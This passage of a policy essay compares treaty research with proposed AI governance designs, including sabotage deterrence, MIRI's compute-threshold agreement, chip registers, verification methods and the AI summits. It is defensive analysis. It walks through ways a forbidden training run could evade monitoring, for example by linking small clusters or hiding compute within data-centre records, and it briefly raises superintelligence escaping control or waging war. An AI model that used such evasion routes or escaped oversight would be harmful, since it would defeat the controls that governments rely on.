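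The method also favours fields with plenty of data. The team compared outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z-statistic of 4, while an effect of 20 percent with a standard error of 10 gives only 2. A useful treaty may therefore look useless if researchers could not measure its effect precisely, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties have been studied too little. Studies disagree even about trade. The first major study of membership in the World Trade Organization found no significant effect on trade, and later ones had conflicting results.

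*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* identifies reciprocity as a clear advantage of trade treaties. If a country breaks a promise to lower a tariff, its partner can withdraw a concession. Human rights treaties lack this remedy, because no government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. Retaliation in kind would be possible for AI but dangerous, since a government that answered a rival's forbidden training run with one of its own would add to the risk. An AI treaty would need other penalties, such as cutting off access to chips or markets. After four decades of research on economic sanctions, researchers still disagree about what makes them succeed.

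Hoffman's team also found that effects were largest when measured from signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty influence governments more than the later legal obligations do. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, or change in order to be allowed to sign. *Labor clauses in trade agreements* describes a study of 12 American trade deals, which found that partner countries improved labour rights before signing, apparently to make themselves more attractive. If AI agreements offered something governments wanted, much of the benefit could likewise come before anyone joined.

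### Governments choose what to join

The hardest problem for all these studies is selection, meaning that members of a treaty differed from non-members before they joined. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is an extreme case. *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation* (Rodriguez, 2019) counted 40 countries that did something the treaty forbids, mainly possessing nuclear weapons, hosting them or relying on an ally's for protection. None of the 40 had signed. A simple comparison of signatories with other countries would therefore have made the treaty look completely effective, even if it had not changed any country's plans.

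In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li found a milder version of this pattern among the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States involved in military conflicts and states with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted thirteen quantitative studies of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was associated with less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address selection directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016).

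Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its circumstances and its general willingness to make international commitments. They measured that willingness by the country's record of joining or refusing other treaties. Lupu had adapted this method from one that political scientists use to place members of the US Congress on a scale according to their votes. Fuhrmann and Lupu then matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of doing so in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

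Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the best statistical evidence that a treaty with a narrow security purpose has worked. Their finding depends on whether the matching captured what governments wanted, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. CSIS distinguishes countries that never wanted nuclear weapons, countries that wanted them but gave in to pressure to join the treaty, and countries whose later leaders regretted joining, but the data record all three simply as members. Few countries have built a bomb, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began, so reclassifying a few cases can change the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

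American pressure might be such a factor. Bell and Anderson (2023) argue that American efforts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons helped keep proliferation slow, and that these efforts are becoming less effective as the United States loses relative power and legitimacy. If the United States pushed the same countries both to join the treaty and to give up their programmes, then American pressure caused some of the apparent effect of membership. That effect could shrink as the pressure weakens, even if every member stayed in the treaty.

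Adjusting for which countries choose to join can also make a treaty look better. Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects in their data, including more child labour. Almost every country has joined that convention, leaving very few non-members for comparison. Lupu applied his method to other human rights treaties and found no evidence that they made things worse. In response, a political scientist used Duck of Minerva's *Human Rights Treaties are Like Virginity Pledges, Part Deux* to withdraw an earlier claim that they did.

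### What governments put in treaties

Treaty texts are easier to study than treaty effects. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) analysed a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. She argues that governments design each agreement to fit the problem they face, and that they tend to provide for punishment where members could gain by cheating.

In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) counted how many agreements in the sample threaten punishment or offer help to members that struggle to comply. The table shows the results.

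| Field | Agreements | With punishment | With help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) | 1 |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) | 1 |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) | 1 |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) | 3 |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) | 6 |

Security agreements rarely provide for punishment, although cheating on them can be disastrous. The NPT doesn't mention punishment, while the coffee agreements of the 1960s set out penalties in great detail. Koremenos thinks negotiators sometimes leave punishment out on purpose, because everyone understands that powerful members will punish cheats anyway. If so, counting punishment clauses would understate enforcement. Counting them can also overstate enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as having a punishment clause because members can complain to the Security Council, but Russia or the United States could veto any action there.

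Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring. Among disarmament agreements, 63 percent give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Governments therefore accept outside monitors when they limit weapons. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate some authority to another body. They delegate to outsiders more often when members have strong reasons to cheat or when there are many members. But they most often delegate the power to settle disputes, which is much weaker than the power to disarm an aggressor.

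Most agreements are also easy to leave. More than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones expire on a set date. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70 percent of agreements let members withdraw and 19 percent let them suspend some obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 of the 234 agreements have no time limit and no clause allowing withdrawal or suspension. A global authority that guaranteed peace would have to be one of these exceptions, because a guarantee against conquest offers little protection if a great power can give notice and leave. An authority that set rules for ordinary AI development could follow the usual practice and let its rules expire.

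Koremenos and two colleagues predicted in 2001 that agreements would cover more issues when governments disagreed about how to share the gains or had strong reasons to cheat, because extra issues give them more to trade. The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology fits this prediction. If it holds for AI, negotiators who set out to write a narrow treaty may widen it to reach agreement.

### Shallow and deep cooperation

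Countries keep most of their treaties most of the time. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that violations mostly come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, so help should do more good than punishment. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far governments depart from what they would have done without it.

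Suppose two governments consider delaying their riskiest AI projects. Each month that one delays is worth 4 to the other. The government that delays loses 1 in the first month and another 3 in the second, because it has to postpone more valuable work.

If both governments delay for one month, each gains 4 − 1 = 3, and a government that cheats saves 1. If both delay for two months, each gains 8 − 4 = 4, but a government that cheats saves 4. If the only available penalty is a loss of 2, the governments will keep a one-month treaty but break a two-month one. Raising each government's gain from 3 to 4 requires a penalty four times as large.

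Governments that know this will sign the one-month treaty and keep it. Someone who studied only compliance might conclude from their perfect record that a weak penalty was enough for any treaty, even though a treaty that required no delay would have a perfect record too.

Depth is different from scope. Minimal oversight is narrow in scope but deep, because a ban on conquest greatly constrains a government that wants its neighbour's land. Comprehensive oversight would combine shallow rules, such as a common form for incident reports, with deep ones, such as a limit on the pace of development.

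Hoffman's team largely avoided this problem by measuring what treaties changed instead of whether members complied. Its finding on enforcement fits Downs and colleagues' argument. But governments accept penalties most readily when they already expect to comply, so treaties with penalty clauses may work better partly because their members were already willing.

### How joining could change behaviour

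Treaties might also change behaviour without formal penalties. In 2005 political scientists debated whether this was true of a commitment by International Monetary Fund members not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Jana von Stein argued that the commitment mostly screened for governments that would have behaved this way anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments, and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sides' estimates.

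A treaty could constrain its members by giving them information about each other. Supporters of the NPT argue in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that its inspections make cheating riskier and give other members less reason to start their own programmes. Even a treaty that only screens for countries already inclined to comply can be informative. Kaplow (2015) argues that a country's choices across several overlapping agreements reveal its preferences better than membership of one. A series of small AI agreements could show which governments were serious before anyone relied on them for something larger.

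A treaty can also work through domestic politics, by giving opposition parties and judges a standard to hold their own government to. Lupu (2013), in *Best Evidence*, argues that independent courts help enforce human rights agreements, but only when they can get evidence. A newspaper can easily prove that the government has closed it, while torture often happens where nobody can document it. A secret training run would be closer to the second case. A government without independent courts would not face this pressure at all.

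Membership may also become a habit. Governments hire staff to file the reports, and leaving attracts attention, even for leaders who regret an earlier government's signature. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But habits take time to form, and rivals developing AI may need to rely on each other within a few years.

### Applying the results to AI

These studies give each side of the debate some support. Advocates of minimal oversight can point to the NPT estimate and to Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties tend to achieve less as more countries negotiate them. A treaty that began with the United States, China and a few others would avoid some of that loss, much as Hayek hoped a smaller League of Nations would. Advocates of comprehensive oversight can answer that the most successful treaties regulate ordinary business and give members a continuing benefit they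 could lose. That supports common rules tied to market access, though it is weak evidence on whether governments would let anyone else set the pace of AI.

The penalties in these data are also milder than those minimal oversight might require. Expulsion works on a government that wants to remain a member, but a government that expected AI to let it dominate the others might not care about being expelled.

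Almost none of the treaties governed a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A treaty that defined dangerous models by their size could be out of date within a year, and developers could build more dangerous models below the limit while every member complied. The statistical studies mostly follow countries over decades, which is too slow to detect such a failure in time to correct it.

Catastrophes are also too rare for useful statistics, so a long period without one, such as the absence of nuclear war since 1945, is weak evidence that a treaty works. If a treaty halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a century without one would be only about 1.7 times as likely with the treaty (61 percent) as without it (37 percent).

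Researchers can partly get around this by counting earlier steps. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted weapons programmes instead of nuclear wars, because a country normally needs a programme before it can use a bomb. For AI, researchers could count forbidden training runs or serious incidents, but they would first have to show that these usually come before a catastrophe and that governments cannot hide them.

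## Design studies of AI agreements

Whether a government could hide a forbidden training run depends on what an agreement forbids, what inspectors may see and who acts on their findings. Researchers have described several designs in enough detail to compare on these points. They range from a standoff with no authority to a broad framework under the United Nations.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state that sees a rival about to dominate the world through AI will sabotage the rival's project. If every major power can do this, and all of them know it, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang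 co-founded the data company Scale AI.

Each government would spy on its rivals and judge for itself when one had gone too far. It could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Ordinary AI development would stay unrestricted. A government that saw a bid for dominance would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They prefer it to a moratorium because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities, and because each side would suspect the other of secretly breaking a treaty that nobody could verify.

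Deterrence fails if a government cannot tell when its rival has crossed the line. One example of such a line, which Hendrycks gave later, is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thought this research would take months to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the most advanced AI work, counters in its essay *Refining MAIM* that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. And the demand for inspections is circular, since a government would use the threat to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

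AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise concludes that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it, or might be unable to retaliate.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a data centre's chips, a training run of 90 days would take about 101. A few weeks' delay would matter little to a government that expects to rule the world or be ruled by a rival. Physical attacks could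 do more damage, but they could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this problem to grow, because better surveillance and computer security could leave missiles as the only threat that still works.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. If they are right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is more important to give them a visible threshold for it. MIRI's essay suggests setting the threshold much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that concentrate them.

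### A treaty against war

In a 2022 article in *AI & Society*, Elias Carayannis and John Draper proposed a Universal Global Peace Treaty. They feared that a state might use superintelligence to conquer the world, or that a superintelligence might go to war on its own behalf. Their treaty would help end existing wars and prevent new ones. A separate convention would deal with cyberweapons and AI. They also hoped that a superintelligence that emerged in a peaceful world might conform to that world's norms.

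The peace treaty on its own falls under scope 1. It forbids war but does not restrict training runs, and it needs little inspection because an invasion is hard to hide. It would have no natural end date. But the UN Charter already forbids the threat or use of force, and unless a new treaty came with new means of enforcement, the Security Council, where five members hold vetoes, would still decide whether to act. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have little more reason to trust the rival's promise than it has now, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's model. The proposal would therefore rely mostly on the convention on AI.

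### The draft superintelligence agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete convention of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Their agreement would postpone superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which could take decades.

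Under the agreement, the United States and China would decide nearly everything. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body under a Director-General would run the system, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join and attend review conferences every three years, but the Council could amend the agreement without their consent.

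The main prohibition is based on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore measure the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations done in training.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
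| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it at the site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train its V3 model, released in 2024. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

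### Why the chip register starts so low

The limit on training would be hard to enforce if developers could hide their chips. Within 120 days, each member would therefore have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The number is this small so that an unregistered cluster would take years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. In the 8-bit format that developers can use for training, an H100 performs at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs achieve only part of that, and Scher and colleagues assume a fairly optimistic 50 percent. Sixteen chips would then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and would reach the limit in about 63 million seconds, or two years. In the slower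 16-bit format, they would need four years.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

If the register started at 100 chips, somebody could train a forbidden model in four months on a cluster they didn't have to declare. Starting below 16 chips would give more protection, but small clusters are the hardest to find. Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips from its size, heat and power lines, but 100 chips draw about 70 kilowatts, about as much as many ordinary buildings.

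Someone could also cheat by connecting several small clusters. Eight groups of 16 chips would reach the limit in about three months if they worked together without loss. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections or work on the same task over a network.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness, which comes from leaving large data centres running so that people can use existing models. If a government expelled the inspectors, a site with 100,000 chips could train a model past the limit within hours. That model would be far from superintelligence, but a training run a thousand times larger would take only about four months. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more time to respond, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

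### Limits on research

Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could get the results of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years with a ninth of the computation, which 16 chips could supply in 81 days. After three years, the same chips would need 27 days. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers.

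The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training across scattered sites, on better AI chips and how to manufacture them. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

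To check this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff. That is far fewer people than would be watched under the universal surveillance Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment it is created, but the basic methods of AI are already in textbooks, and millions of people have studied them.

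### Inspection, force and withdrawal

Inspectors would stay at the data centres, with cameras and meters to show what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell whether the chips were being used lawfully, the owner would have to switch them off. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. The United States and China would also keep spying on each other, and would receive everything the technical body learned.

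A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the order would need the agreement of every Council member, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory, though a refusal would at least alert the other side. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

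If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined the agreement. Other members would promise not to retaliate. An attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, stop once the danger had passed and take no territory. The Council would review the attack, but if that also requires consensus, either great power could block a finding against itself.

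The draft thus keeps the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but gives governments more visible grounds for carrying them out, because an undeclared hall full of chips is easier to recognise than automated research inside a lawful company. It is still doubtful that China would let the United States bomb one of its data centres without responding, even if it had signed an agreement allowing this.

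The agreement has no end date. Its designers suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a long record of success and the world has strong protections against misuse. Any Council member could keep the restrictions in place by withholding consent. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters, and it may still be attacked if it then pursues superintelligence. These exit terms are much stricter than those in most of the treaties Koremenos studied.

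Preventing superintelligence is a scope 2 aim, because the designers regard it as an irreversible catastrophe. The authority's powers would extend beyond scope 2. It would approve medium-sized training runs and keep a list of permitted techniques, which is a form of licensing and belongs to scope 3. It could also cap world production of AI chips and lower the limit on the size of training runs, which applies whether or not a model shows any sign of danger. It would therefore control the pace of general-purpose AI, a scope 4 power. It would not decide who received the profits or which industries could use existing models. Someone who favours minimal oversight could accept the aim but object that the authority would be a comprehensive regulator of AI development.

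Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up in control of superintelligence. This is a good reply for readers who share their expectations about superintelligence, but much less persuasive for those who expect slower progress or think many competitors will keep pace with one another. They also say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and outline a gradual start with declarations about data centres, advance notice of large training runs and secure lines between officials.

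### What inspectors can verify

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, provided they had strong political will and the monitored countries cooperated. Most of the methods in the paper still needed years of development.

The methods available now are simple. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. These methods require a lot of access, which again raises Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets.

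Better technology could reduce the need for access. A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a server received the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip could be at most 1,500 km from that server, because nothing travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could have another machine answer in its place.

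Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Groups training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly means sending text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow links to the outside could therefore serve users but contribute little to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only small changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site.

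Inspectors could also account for how a data centre had used its computing time. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run could fit into 4 percent of them, and records that explained 95 percent of the work would not rule one out. Inspectors could test the records by repeating a sample of the declared tasks, but they would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak anything.

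Another option is a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip that checks what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure controls of this general kind, and expected the best versions to take another two to five years.

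It is also much easier to tell whether a data centre is training a new model than to tell what people are doing with an existing one. The draft agreement concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and an agreement signed in late 2026 might also have to require monitoring of how people use them. That would be more intrusive, and nobody yet knows how to do it comprehensively.

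### MIRI's four scenarios

MIRI prefers a halt because it expects the alternatives to end badly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- a halt, which countries prepare for by building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development on demand;
- an American national project that races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide;
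- light-touch regulation, in which private companies continue much as they do now;
- a standoff based on threats of sabotage.

They rated the risks of each as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
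| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they depend heavily on the belief that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. A reader who thought alignment was nearly solved would lower the ratings in the first column for the national project and light-touch regulation. The national project would still look dangerous, because other countries might fight to stop it and its leaders might keep the power they gained.

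For the threat of sabotage to work, security at AI companies would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough to let rival governments watch the work and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher doubt that light-touch regulation can last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. They are also sceptical of Buterin's proposal to rely on defensive technology, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

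They accept that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". Somebody would have to decide when to resume development and under what rules. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their restrictions is a globally monitored project to develop AI. The halt could therefore end with the comprehensive oversight that advocates of a narrow mandate hoped to avoid.

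The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, because a government could want the ability to stop without wanting to stop now. But building the switch would require much of the same chip tracking as a halt, and whoever controlled it would have some of the same power over everyone else.

### What slowing AI could gain and cost

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, takes a more divided view. He supports building the ability to slow AI development and thinks a wiser civilisation would probably already be using it. The main benefit is that researchers would have more time to make each generation of AI safe before developers build the next. More time helps even if AI does most of the safety research, and even a short or partial slowdown could be valuable.

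He also thinks people overestimate how strongly a race forces each side to continue. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Your country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent.

The value of holding back then depends on how bad it would be for the rival to lead. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 1 and a world led by the rival *r*, and that mutual restraint leads to an outcome worth halfway between the last two. Racing alone is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *r*) / 2, which is higher whenever *r* is above about 0.11. On these figures, a government would break a mutual slowdown only if it thought a world led by its rival was worth less than about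 a ninth of one it led itself. Minimal oversight could make a voluntary slowdown easier to sustain by raising *r*, much as it could reduce enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Carlsmith warns that real governments may not reason this way. A government that dismissed the danger from AI might race regardless of what its rivals did, and would see no reason to sign an agreement. A company or country with a lead could slow down alone, but only while its lead lasted. A developer that dropped out would leave the others racing.

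He worries most that an international slowdown would concentrate power. Countries that wanted to stop dangerous work while allowing safety research would need someone to decide which projects could go ahead. He doubts that a world body with a state's monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from AI. Restraint could also give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. If progress built up during a pause and then arrived all at once, society would have less chance to adapt. He concludes that these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefits of a slowdown even while serious danger remained, and he opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign for one.

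### A framework under the United Nations

The broadest design would give far more countries a say. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a global platform for AI with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries.

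The platform would coordinate existing UN bodies, set standards and oversee how members applied them. International conventions could gradually turn its standards into obligations. Companies and research institutes would have to assess risks in a standard way and share information about their models, computing power and data. Reviewers would publish assessments of how well governments kept their commitments.

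Unlike MIRI's proposal, the framework sets no fixed ceiling on training. Outright prohibitions would come mainly in emergencies, when countries could jointly suspend a risky experiment, stop the deployment of a model or freeze its funding. The platform would be a permanent institution, with regular reviews to keep its standards up to date.

Much of the programme concerns development. Poor countries would get help with training and regulation, money from AI development funds, and access to computing power, algorithms and data. Governments would also coordinate how they manage chips and other scarce resources to prevent monopolies. Common standards fall under scope 3, and sharing the technology under scope 4.

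These plans could attract countries that see little benefit in a treaty that only imposes restrictions. But the platform, like the General Assembly, would have no power to enforce its decisions, and its conventions would bind only the countries that ratified them. The proposed penalties include damage to a government's reputation, which might persuade it to file an overdue report but probably wouldn't persuade a great power to stop an experiment it expected to bring a decisive lead.

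The two written frameworks also treat chips in opposite ways. MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement and concentrate member countries' chips in as few places as practical. The World Internet Conference criticises export controls and wants computing power to flow across borders. Remote access is a possible compromise, since MIRI's draft would let people elsewhere use chips in monitored data centres. A hospital in Kenya could then run a medical model on a computer in another country, though that country could still turn the computer off.

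## The record of governments negotiating over AI

No government has adopted any of these designs. Since Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments have mostly signed declarations and set up forums. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China also agreed on a few loosely worded points. Each step gives a little evidence of how much oversight states will accept before a disaster forces them to decide.

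### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed in a declaration at Bletchley that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required little of them beyond further talks, but it concentrated on dangers in scope 2, such as misuse in biotechnology and loss of control.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to state in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. No other result of the summits comes as close to a limit on dangerous capabilities. But each company sets its own level and can change it, and no government committed to punishing a company that broke its promise.

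The later summits dealt less with catastrophic risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the text was unclear about global governance and neglected harder questions of national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China joined about 90 countries and international organisations in endorsing a declaration on spreading AI's benefits.

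Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the subject moved from scope 2 to scope 4 and the number of signatories roughly tripled. This suggests that rivals can agree on more than survival. But the later summits also invited more countries, and the New Delhi commitments are voluntary, so signing required very little of governments.

One treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, legally obliges states that ratify it to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The convention leaves out national defence, allows exceptions for national security, and lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Members review one another's progress but cannot impose penalties.

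### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI and report every year, and a Global Dialogue in which all member states can discuss how to govern AI. Neither can make rules. The Assembly approved the list of experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The one forum open to every government therefore cannot address war between states, the danger that advocates of minimal oversight care about most.

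The first round of the Dialogue involved months of consultations on several continents and a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In September its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. A recurring theme was protecting children from harm by AI, which is a matter of ordinary regulation. The Center argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities.

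The AI panel could be more useful than the Dialogue. Expert panels helped members of the Montreal Protocol tighten their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals as the science improved. But those members had already agreed on limits, and governments have no comparable agreement on AI that the panel's findings could change.

### Why Washington rejects global governance

At a summit of American partners in Washington in June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked "the myth of AI global governance" developing in the United Nations or in a new organisation that China had proposed (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a declaration there urging governments to treat AI as an opportunity instead of looking first for ways to restrict it. Landau said more than 20 countries supported the declaration.

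Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that Trump repeated the rejection at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026.

The administration's several reasons count against different kinds of oversight. Landau said that American companies, not governments, had built the most advanced technology. His point resembles Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. It is a reason to keep a global authority out of ordinary development, but not a reason to let anyone build a model that helps terrorists make a virus.

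Landau also said that no state-directed rival could keep pace with the American private sector. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, even a narrow limit is unwelcome when it would slow the United States. But his complaint about the United Nations and the Chinese proposal is partly about who would be in charge. An agreement that Washington negotiated directly with Beijing might avoid that objection.

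The administration has supported some international enforcement. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. This is a scope 2 aim, and the United States had already given up biological weapons.

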